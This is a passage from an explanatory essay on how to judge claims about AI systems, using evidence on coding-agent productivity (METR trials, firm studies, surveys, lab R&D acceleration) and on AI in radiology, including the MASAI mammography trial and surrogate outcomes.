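The same questions apply to an AI agent that handles customer accounts for an energy supplier. Suppose its maker announces that the agent resolves 97% of cases correctly.

That figure depends first on which cases the agent handles. Waymo began in Phoenix, which has wide roads and little rain, and added harder cities later. The supplier's agent may similarly receive only simple requests in English, while disputed bills go straight to staff. Starting with easy cases is sensible, but the 97% then applies only to those cases and will probably fall when the agent gets the rest.

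A system's record may also depend on human help. Waymo's cars can request information from a remote worker in confusing situations, so their crash record reflects the performance of both the cars and the workers. When a person supervises the system, their contribution can be very large. Suppose a car with a safety driver crashes once in a million miles. The car might be excellent, or it might make a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles while the driver catches 99 out of 100. In the second case, removing the driver would make crashes 100 times as frequent. You can distinguish the two cases by asking how often people intervene and what would have happened if they hadn't. For the energy supplier, this means counting the cases that staff quietly reopened and corrected.

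How reliable the system has to be depends on how much harm a failure does and who suffers it. If the agent puts one customer in 1,000 on the wrong tariff and the supplier refunds £30, the supplier can treat errors as a business expense. The same error rate is intolerable if the agent wrongly disconnects customers who rely on dialysis machines at home, and those customers bear a risk that the supplier chose. Pedestrians are in the same position with self-driving cars. Failures can also do serious damage to companies. Teoh and colleagues note that a single crash was enough to shut down Uber's self-driving programme, after a test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and that another crash shut down Cruise's in 2023. A good average safety record over millions of miles would not have saved either programme, so a buyer should ask about the worst failure as well as the usual rate.

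## Measuring what users gain: the case of coding

A system can work dependably and still leave its users no better off, because they might have done just as well without it. Measuring the gain therefore requires an estimate of how they would have done, and researchers have three main ways to get one. They can run a randomised trial, in which chance decides who uses the tool. They can compare people who have adopted the tool with people who adopt it later, whose results before adoption suggest how the first group would have done without it. Or they can ask users how much they think the tool helps them.

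Researchers have tried all three on AI coding tools, and the results range from a slowdown to a fourfold gain. They are easier to compare as uplift, the factor by which a tool multiplies a person's output. A programmer who does the same work in 20% less time has an uplift of 1/0.8, or 1.25, while one who takes 20% longer has an uplift of 1/1.2, or about 0.83, which is a loss.

### The trial in which AI slowed people down

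Early trials gave developers set exercises and found that AI made them 21% to 56% faster. One exercise was to write a very basic web server, which differs from most programming jobs and probably closely resembles code in the models' training data. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR studied real work instead in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers each listed tasks that needed doing on an open-source project and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed on each task.

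Becker and colleagues set the tasks before developers learned whether they could use AI, because developers who choose their tasks afterwards can make AI look better, for example by splitting one job into three. They then measured the time to finish each task, including any changes that reviewers asked for. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and earned $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI features, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

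Beforehand, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and experts in economics and machine learning predicted savings of 38% or 39%. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The size of the slowdown is uncertain, but the developers were almost certainly wrong to think AI had saved them time, even though they had just done the work themselves.

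The setting explains much of the slowdown. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average and knew them so well that they needed less help. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and more than half of the developers had never used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might well help elsewhere, and that later models might help even in this setting. Anyone who cites the trial in December 2026 as proof that AI slows programmers down is relying on results from tools about a year and a half old.

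### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that it could no longer trust its method.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 16, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer | 0.84 |
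| Ten of them, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 |

Both of the later estimates could be due to chance, but METR thinks they probably understate the gains from AI, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without it. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made it harder to recruit people who found it a nuisance to work without AI.

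Suppose a developer has ten tasks. On eight of them, each two hours long, AI saves 5% of the time. The other two would take 20 hours each by hand and two with AI, so she keeps them out of the trial. The trial measures a saving of 5%, although AI has cut her total from 56 hours to about 19, a saving of 66%. But without AI she might have skipped the two long tasks, in which case 66% is too high.

The time measurements had also become unreliable, because some developers did other work while an agent was running and could not say how long the task had taken them. One developer completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden.

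*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a blogger's reanalysis (TFD, 2026), gives an idea of how much the missing tasks and developers could matter. AI saved 6% of the time over the whole sample, 12% on tasks where the developer had expected to save at least an hour, and up to 25% for the developer who gained most. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing and resembled those at the high end, which raised the overall saving to about 20%, an uplift of 1.25. TFD describes this guess as deliberately generous, but the missing tasks could also be unlike anything in the sample, such as the 20-hour tasks on which one developer would save 90%.

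METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot from late November in which every participant had eight hours of their own working time to speed up the same model-training script. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, an uplift of 1.8 over the older model.

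This doesn't measure the uplift over working without AI, which is larger if Opus 4.6 helped at all. It also comes from a task that suits AI unusually well, because every attempt can be scored by timing it. On a similar test, Anthropic reported that its models sped up training code about threefold in May 2025 and about 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The gain from a newer model is probably smaller than 1.8 on messier work.

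### Comparing adopters with later adopters

Firms are rarely assigned a tool at random, but they buy it at different times, so early buyers can be compared with later ones. Suppose firm A gives its programmers agents in January, and by June its monthly output of pull requests has risen from 100 to 130. Firm B waits until July, and over the same six months its output rises from 100 to 110, perhaps because both firms' customers are asking for more. The estimated effect of the agents is the difference between the two increases, 20 pull requests a month. This estimate is right only if both firms' output would have grown by the same amount without the agents. If A bought agents because it had just hired better engineers, the estimate would also include the extra output from those engineers.

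Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, applied this method to 718 firms, using records of 300 million events such as code changes, closed tasks and calendar meetings. The records came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. Firms that adopted agents wrote 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. Older assistants that only suggest code had smaller effects, 12% and 5%, neither statistically significant.

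Chen and Stratton then measured finished work by counting completed projects and tasks marked done once their code was in use. They found no detectable rise in either count, and could rule out a rise of more than 12% but not a smaller one. The estimated time an engineer would need for each task also stayed the same, which suggests that a shift to bigger tasks wasn't masking a gain in output.

A firm counts as an adopter once it has the tools, even if half of its engineers don't use them, so these figures understate the effect on people who use agents heavily. The data also end in March 2026, when many firms were still learning to use agents and the current models did not exist.

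*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a single software company for one month longer. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limits and encouraged people to experiment, so its results are nearer to the best case than to the average.

He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept rising with practice to about 1.5 times its earlier level. Output for the company as a whole reached nearly twice its earlier level in April 2026, the tenth month. Either something besides AI helped, or the strict month-by-month comparison misses part of AI's effect.

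Developers with a target for pull requests can meet it by splitting the same work into smaller ones, but that did not happen in the study by He and colleagues. Pull requests grew larger, with proportionally more new features and bug fixes, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Larger pull requests are still weak evidence of more work, because AI writes wordier code than people do, and the study did not measure finished projects. Chen and Stratton also found a clear rise in pull requests, but most of that gain had disappeared by the time the work was finished.

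The method's main weakness is that developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The enthusiasts who started early at this company were already far more productive than their colleagues, so He and colleagues compared each person with his or her own past. That comparison can also mislead. In a study they cite, 16,223 Microsoft engineers produced about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most, but some of that increase may come from deadlines, which can lead an engineer to both write more code and use more AI.

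### The review bottleneck

Extra code may not become extra software if someone has to review it first. Suppose a team writes 20 changes a week and its reviewers have time for 22. With AI agents, the team writes 26. It now finishes only 22, a gain of 10%, and the backlog grows by four changes a week. If the changes also take 20% longer to review because AI wrote them, the reviewers get through only about 18 a week, fewer than the team finished before it had agents.

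Chen and Stratton found signs of this. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests per reviewer doubled.

Later figures point the same way. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) reports that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub by June 2026. It also cites data on 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros AI, which compared each organisation's periods of highest and lowest AI use. In the high-use periods, the median time a change spent in review was more than five times as long, and 31.3% more changes were merged without any review. Faros sells tools for measuring such problems, and other things surely changed between the two periods, but a fivefold difference could be considerably overstated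 and still be large.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) compares studies that reach opposite conclusions about whether agents' pull requests are larger, whether maintainers accept them and how much effort they take to review. Many of those studies use the same dataset and differ only in the agents, projects and cut-offs they include. Some projects are also dropping out of the data. Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer hasn't vouched for, and other projects have turned off pull requests.

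Companies can remove the bottleneck by letting AI review the code. At He and colleagues' company, automated reviewers soon covered more changes than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that engineers later had to undo stayed flat, and so did the number of follow-up fixes. This is the best evidence so far that a company's engineers can check less without letting through more faults. But it covers only faults noticed by April 2026, and a design that makes the code harder to change may not cause trouble for years.

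### Asking the users

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three different ways how much more *valuable* their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

People can be right about their speed and still gain less than it suggests, because AI changes what they choose to do. If a researcher builds a dashboard in an hour that would have taken two days by hand, the speed-up on that task is about 16-fold. But if nobody would have spent two days on the dashboard, its value is closer to an hour's work. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and that the engineer in charge estimated a person would have needed four years to do the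 same. The fixes were worth having, but no company would have assigned somebody to them for four years, so four years of saved labour is the wrong measure of the gain.

Even the answers about value are probably too high. METR looked closely at the seven people who reported a gain of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know how wrong developers were in the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who like AI may have been more likely to answer.

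In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and their median estimate was that they produced four times as much with AI as they would without it. Anthropic asked about projects that people would have worked on anyway, which should reduce the dashboard problem, but it still expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

People also use surveys to support the opposite claim. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited a staff survey as part of its argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic's summary had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, based on other evidence.

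Surveys are still useful for tracking trends. The same respondents put their gain in value at 1.3 a year earlier and expected 2.5 a year later. If people exaggerate by a similar amount each year, the reported rise is more reliable than the reported level.

### From eight times the code to an uplift

Another approach estimates uplift from a company's output, as Kwa did with the eightfold rise in Anthropic's merged code per person. The simplest version of the formula raises 8 to the power of the share of the job that coding made up before the rise. If that share was one half, the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

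The formula assumes a value for the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how well extra code makes up for a shortage of other work. When Kwa varied that value, the result hardly changed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (code is a poor substitute) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (the simple formula) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
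| 2 (code is a good substitute) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers with fast agents would spend fewer hours coding and more on everything else. To merge eight times the code in less time, they must have become far faster per hour. If code is a good substitute, they would code nearly all week, so a smaller speed-up per hour would produce the same eightfold rise. The two effects almost cancel when the rise is close to eightfold, by mathematical coincidence.

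The value of the extra code is harder to estimate. If AI speeds up low-stakes code the most, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. The correction for wordiness comes from METR's 2025 trial, in which pull requests were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when developers could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code, and both adjustments together give an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1.

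Kwa keeps a higher central estimate, 2.5, partly because he doubts that wordiness explains more than a factor of two. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, before most of the eightfold rise, so the increase after that can't have come mainly from replacing human code with wordier AI code.

A sceptic can get a much lower number with plausible assumptions. Kwa's colleagues at METR use AI to write a lot of code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as code to diagram every dependency between a project's tasks. If Anthropic's new code is 1.5 times as wordy, and half of what remains after adjusting for that is nearly worthless code of this kind, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 2.7, and the square root of that is about 1.6. The model also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, but writing code with agents is fun, and people may do more of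 it than their research needs.

Kwa also assumed that AI helps only with code, which biases the estimate downward. If AI made the other half of the job 1.3 times as productive, the simple estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. An uplift between 1.6 and 3.2 is a wide range for a company that has published more about its own coding than almost any other. Anthropic could narrow it by measuring how many lines it could delete from its new code without losing any function.

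### Are the AI companies themselves getting faster?

If AI multiplies programmers' output, the companies with the best models and the most expert users should be improving their products faster, though by less than the multiplier, because AI research also needs computing power, which faster programmers don't add. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which research speed is roughly (labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45. An uplift of 2.8 for researchers then speeds up research by a factor of only 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8. Doubling research speed would need an uplift of about 3.5.

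METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic looking for such an effect. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the result. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, AI raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier rate, which matches Kwa's simplest estimate. The agreement is encouraging but may be luck, since METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

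Outsiders can't check it either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators and that the private version put the central estimate just below two, which would mean the public statement described a speedup of almost double.

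The share of Google's new code written by AI rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and then to 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Engineers review all the AI-written code. One complex code migration took a sixth of the time such work had taken a year earlier. Yet *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Google DeepMind safety report from October, concluded that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research. It also found that AI was automating parts of the work but that people remained involved.

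Then on 29 November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may both be true, since a lab can release models more often without improving them faster. Research may also be getting harder, in which case AI's help could be keeping the pace from falling. But the October report deserves more weight until Google publishes a newer assessment, because it contains a formal finding and Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview.

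### Is coding solved?

Cherny's claim that coding is "largely solved" had four testable readings, and they fare very differently in December 2026.

| Reading | Verdict | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An agent writes the code when an expert directs it on a small, recent codebase and reviews the result | Holds | Experts going back to writing much of their code by hand |
| An agent does the same on any codebase, however old or large | Not shown; the best data are from spring | Old codebases showing the gains that new ones already show |
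| The code needs no human check | Does not hold | Reviewers finding almost nothing to correct over many thousands of changes |
| Agents replace software engineers | Does not hold so far; no good data since March | Early adopters cutting engineers relative to later adopters while finishing as much work |

The evidence that AI speeds up work on small, recent codebases is now hard to dispute. By the end of He and colleagues' study, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests, and the gains were largest in code started since 2022. An uplift factor of 1.5 to 2.5 seems a fair guess for skilled developers doing this kind of work, though no randomised trial has confirmed it. Developers' refusal to work without AI also supports the claim, but less than it seems to, because developers in the 2025 trial liked AI even while it was slowing them down.

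The claim is least certain for old codebases. He and colleagues found hardly any gain in the company's older code, whose core dates from 2012. Google's 75% suggests that AI can write most of the new code even in an enormous codebase, but typing the code is the easier part of working on one. The newest models could well have closed much of the gap since April, and an equally careful study would show whether they have. For now, a bank with 30-year-old software should not assume that a start-up's experience applies to it.

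The companies' own accounts contradict the claim that no human check is needed. Google's engineers still review the code that AI writes. At Anthropic, Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, as judged by another copy of Claude. That was up 50 percentage points in six months, but about one session in four still didn't meet that standard. In the METR study, maintainers rejected about half of the fixes that had passed automated tests, but the study used older models, so the rejection rate is probably lower now. The strongest case for doing without human checks is that the rate of undone changes stayed flat at the company in He and colleagues' study while people reviewed less carefully, though they were still reviewing.

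Chen and Stratton found no detectable fall in employment at firms that adopted agents. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, but for engineers they could only rule out a fall of more than 13.8%, so the study could have missed a loss of a dozen engineers in every 100. Hong tested six models on work beyond code, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on any task, which is another reason to doubt that agents can replace engineers. An engineer's job includes a good deal of work like Epoch's, such as deciding what to measure and noticing that a result is wrong. If agents learn to do that part too, engineering jobs could fall quickly, and we could not predict that from data that end in March 2026.

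## Checking whether final outcomes have changed: the case of radiology

Nobody can yet say whether agents will replace software engineers, but we have ten years of data on a similar claim about radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference that people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

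Hinton predicted that AI would take over diagnosis from images, and he advised people to stop training radiologists. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, treats the prediction and the advice separately. Hinton understood neural networks as well as anyone. But his advice also depended on what radiologists do all day, who pays for scans and who gets sued, and he had no special knowledge of those.

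Hinton has since given up part of the claim. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*, he told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. In June 2026, he called his original claim "a bad prediction" in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*. His idea of a radiologist had come from a former student who interpreted scans and never talked to people. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but he gives no date, so no observation could prove him wrong.

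### Ten years of figures

On test images, Hinton was roughly right. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Studies of mammograms, or breast X-rays, often report AUC, the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen scan with cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. According to *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, AI had an average AUC of 0.87 and radiologists 0.81 in studies where both read the same test set. But AI was only about level with the decisions that radiologists had made in ordinary screening. Radiologists may read differently in a test. Mousa cites a study of 27 mammogram readers in which accuracy on a test set had almost no correlation with accuracy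 on real patients.

Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, found 1,614 AI devices on the list kept by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, in September 2026, of which 1,230 are for radiology. The FDA authorised 18 AI devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025. However, 1,553 of the listed devices came through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale and usually needs no new clinical trial. Being on the list is therefore weak evidence that a product helps anybody.

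Hospitals have been slower to use them. About half of American radiologists use AI in some way, according to *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, an opinion piece on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Mousa cites a 2025 survey in which only 19% of those who had started using AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

In May 2026 Fortune reported that the United States had about 10% more active radiologists than ten years earlier, with average pay of $571,000. Mousa, using a different pay figure, estimates that pay has risen 48% since 2015. Consumer prices rose by more than a third over the same decade, so the increase after inflation was closer to 9%. Hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training posts in 2025.

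Some figures make the radiology boom look bigger than it is. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff has grown by 55% since 2016, as Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* notes, but that is more than five times the national rate. In AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*, researchers at Yale report that the number of radiologists per person has hardly changed in fifteen years. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, contrasts Hinton's forecast with a shortage of about 600 imaging staff in the San Francisco Bay Area, but those are technologists, who take the scans, and Hinton's forecast was about the doctors who read them.

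The shortage of radiologists is real but not overwhelming. Radiology Business' *Best of the Week* (2026) reports that about 1,470 openings had gone unfilled for two months or more in June 2026, mostly in certain states. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so if hospitals had followed Hinton's advice and stopped taking trainees in 2017, five yearly classes of a little over 1,000 doctors each would be missing by now. The country would be short of another 5,000 or so.

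Evidence about patients' health is the scarcest. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They found registered trials for 34 devices, and only three of those trials had a main outcome that patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Most of the others measured accuracy. Radiology had 1,059 devices and three registered trials. The search relied partly on links in the FDA's summaries, so it probably missed trials that hospitals or universities ran later. Even if it missed nine out of ten trials, the great majority of devices would still have no trial evidence about patients' health.

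### Why accurate software did not replace radiologists

A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on tasks such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. These other tasks only partly explain why software has not replaced radiologists. If software took over all the interpreting and nothing else changed, hospitals could do the same work with 36% fewer radiologists, a severe loss for the profession. Radiologists who work remotely would lose more, because they do little except interpret images.

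But the software can't take over all the interpreting. As Mousa explains, most products look for one condition in one type of scan, so a radiologist would need dozens to cover a day's work. Tools for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer make up about 60% of the models but cover only a minority of American scans. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford University says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can also slow radiology down, because a radiologist has to check what each tool flags.

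Accuracy also falls when a tool reads scans from hospitals that did not supply its training data, where machines and patients may differ. Mousa reports drops of up to 20 percentage points. Among models that the FDA cleared in 2024 and whose makers stated the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from a single hospital. A radiologist told Mousa about a tool that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

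Liability for mistakes is another obstacle to replacing radiologists with software. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and insurers worry that one faulty program could harm many patients at once. Many insurance contracts now cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed. IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic damage in photographs of the eye, is an exception. It is allowed to work without a doctor, but only on sufficiently sharp photographs of adults who have not already been diagnosed with such damage. Its maker covers the clinic's losses if the software gets one of these cases wrong. To use other tools without a radiologist, a hospital would have to find an insurer willing to cover them and negotiate exceptions to the usual billing rules.

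Finally, faster reading leads doctors to order more scans, which is the reason Hinton now gives first. Suppose AI halved the time spent on interpretation, and the rest of a radiologist's work grew in line with the number of scans. Each scan would take 82% as much of a radiologist's time as before, so 22% more scans would restore the original demand for radiologists. Larger increases have happened. Many American hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, and imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. When Vancouver General Hospital made the same change, its radiologists became 27% more productive on ordinary X-rays and 98% more productive on CT scans within a year. Scanners improved too, so faster reading probably caused only part of the 60% rise in imaging.

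None of this proves that AI has had no effect on radiologists' jobs. The number of training posts limits how many radiologists there can be, so if AI reduced demand for them, vacancies and pay would fall long before the headcount did. The 10% growth over a decade could also be less than there would have been without AI. A better test would compare branches of radiology with many AI tools, such as breast imaging, with branches that have few, such as thyroid imaging, before and after the tools arrived. Gans goes too far in taking the profession's good health as evidence that AI won't displace people in other jobs, because malpractice insurance and licensing don't protect most other workers.

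### A surrogate that failed

American medicine has already adopted one generation of computer aids based on a surrogate outcome. In the 1990s companies developed software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and radiologists in trials were more accurate with it. The FDA approved it in 1998. From 2001 Medicare, the government insurer for older Americans, paid radiologists $7 extra for each mammogram they read with it, and by 2010 they were using it for about 74% of the country's mammograms.

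Researchers then looked at 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics. At the seven clinics that had adopted the software, doctors did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. A 2004 experiment suggests one reason. Specialists who read films with the software's prompts identified barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without it identified 68%. The gap was widest where the software had missed the cancer, so the readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark to mean there was no cancer. Medicare stopped paying extra for use of the software in 2018.

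### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on today's AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read with or without AI support. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (*The Lancet*, January 2026). Between April 2021 and December 2022 the trial enrolled 105,934 women and later excluded 19. For 52,872 of the rest, two radiologists read every mammogram, the normal practice in Sweden. For the other 53,043, the software first scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

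The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, or within two years of a last screening, after a mammogram that seemed clear. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review from September 2026, summarises an earlier analysis of the same trial, which is the source of the figures for workload and for cancers found at screening.

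| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who got the all-clear (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
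| Mammogram readings by radiologists | 44.2% fewer | |

Women in the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The rates correspond to about 82 cases in the AI group and 93 in the comparison group, and chance alone typically shifts the difference between two such counts by about 13. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to count AI as no worse if the results ruled out a 20% increase, which they narrowly did. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI was not much worse and may well be better, but not the claim that it reduced interval cancers by 12%.

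The rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, is statistically significant but harder to interpret. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. For the AI group, using rates per 1,000 women, that is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Even with as many interval cancers as the other group, the AI group would have had a sensitivity of 78%, just because its radiologists found more cancers at screening. They found 1.4 more per 1,000 women, but the AI group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000.

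So most of the extra cancers, about 1.2 per 1,000, would not have come to light before the next screening. Some would probably have been found at that screening, and finding them early may have spared those women harsher treatment. Others might never have caused any trouble, and *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* counts such finds as a harm because women have unnecessary surgery or years of check-ups. Chance may also explain some of the gap. The next screening round can help separate these explanations, because radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group if AI brought diagnoses forward. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says in Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* that researchers need to follow these women through further rounds to learn the long-term benefits and risks.

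The cut in workload is the best-supported gain. About nine in ten examinations went to a single radiologist, so 100 women needed roughly 110 readings instead of 200. But radiologists may have saved less time than these figures suggest, because the examinations that the software sent to two readers may take longer to read. The saving also depends on Sweden's practice of having two radiologists read every mammogram. In South Korea's screening programme, one radiologist reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to cut. A study there found 13.8% more cancers with AI support, which suggests that the benefit in such countries would be better detection.

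Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, bears more directly on whether AI can replace radiologists. AI reading alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). Mitchell Katz, who runs New York's public hospitals, has said the hospitals could "replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment". He has a case for screening mammograms, but although the software has improved, he is repeating Hinton's mistake of ten years earlier by extending the claim to all of radiology.

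### What a trial of deaths would need

Breast screening is meant to reduce deaths from breast cancer, and every outcome in the MASAI table is a surrogate for that. Interval cancers are a closer surrogate than cancers found at screening, because they include the ones that grew fast enough to cause symptoms. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version of the software that MASAI used with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but for interval cancers the share stayed at about 45%. The improvement on cancers that radiologists had already found is therefore not good evidence that the newer version is better at finding the ones they miss.

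MASAI was far too small to measure deaths. If a fraction *p*₁ of the women in one group die of breast cancer and *p*₂ in the other, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about

7.84 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

women in each group. Suppose that 4 women in 1,000 die of breast cancer within 15 years when two radiologists read their mammograms, and that AI lowers this by a tenth, to 3.6. The trial would need about 370,000 women in each group, seven times as many as MASAI had. If AI lowered deaths by a twentieth, it would need 1.5 million. The smaller effect is more likely, because trials that compared screening with no screening at all found that it cut breast cancer deaths by roughly a fifth, and better reading of the same images can add only a part of that.

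The women would also have to stay in their groups through several screening rounds, and half of them would go without AI for years after the evidence had begun to favour it. By the time enough deaths had occurred, the version tested would no longer be on sale. Probably nobody will ever run such a trial, and it would be silly to refuse all AI in screening until somebody does. A health service short of radiologists would need 44% fewer readings with AI and would probably miss no more cancers, so it can reasonably adopt AI now, but it can't yet claim that AI saves lives.

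### Outcomes that arrive sooner

Most claims are easier to check than this one. Claims about sepsis are an example, because it kills within days or weeks. Software to detect sepsis has a poor record. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a study of one product, used at more than half of American hospitals, that missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all admitted patients. Suppose a hospital group installs a newer product and reports a year later that the death rate among sepsis patients has fallen from 20% to 16%.

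The final outcome is the number of people who die, and the death rate among patients diagnosed with sepsis can fall while that number stays the same. If the group had 1,000 sepsis patients a year and 200 died, the death rate was 20%. If the software then picks out another 250 mild cases who would have recovered anyway, the rate falls to 16% (200 in 1,250), although 200 people still die. Counting deaths among all admitted patients, whether or not they were diagnosed with sepsis, removes this problem.

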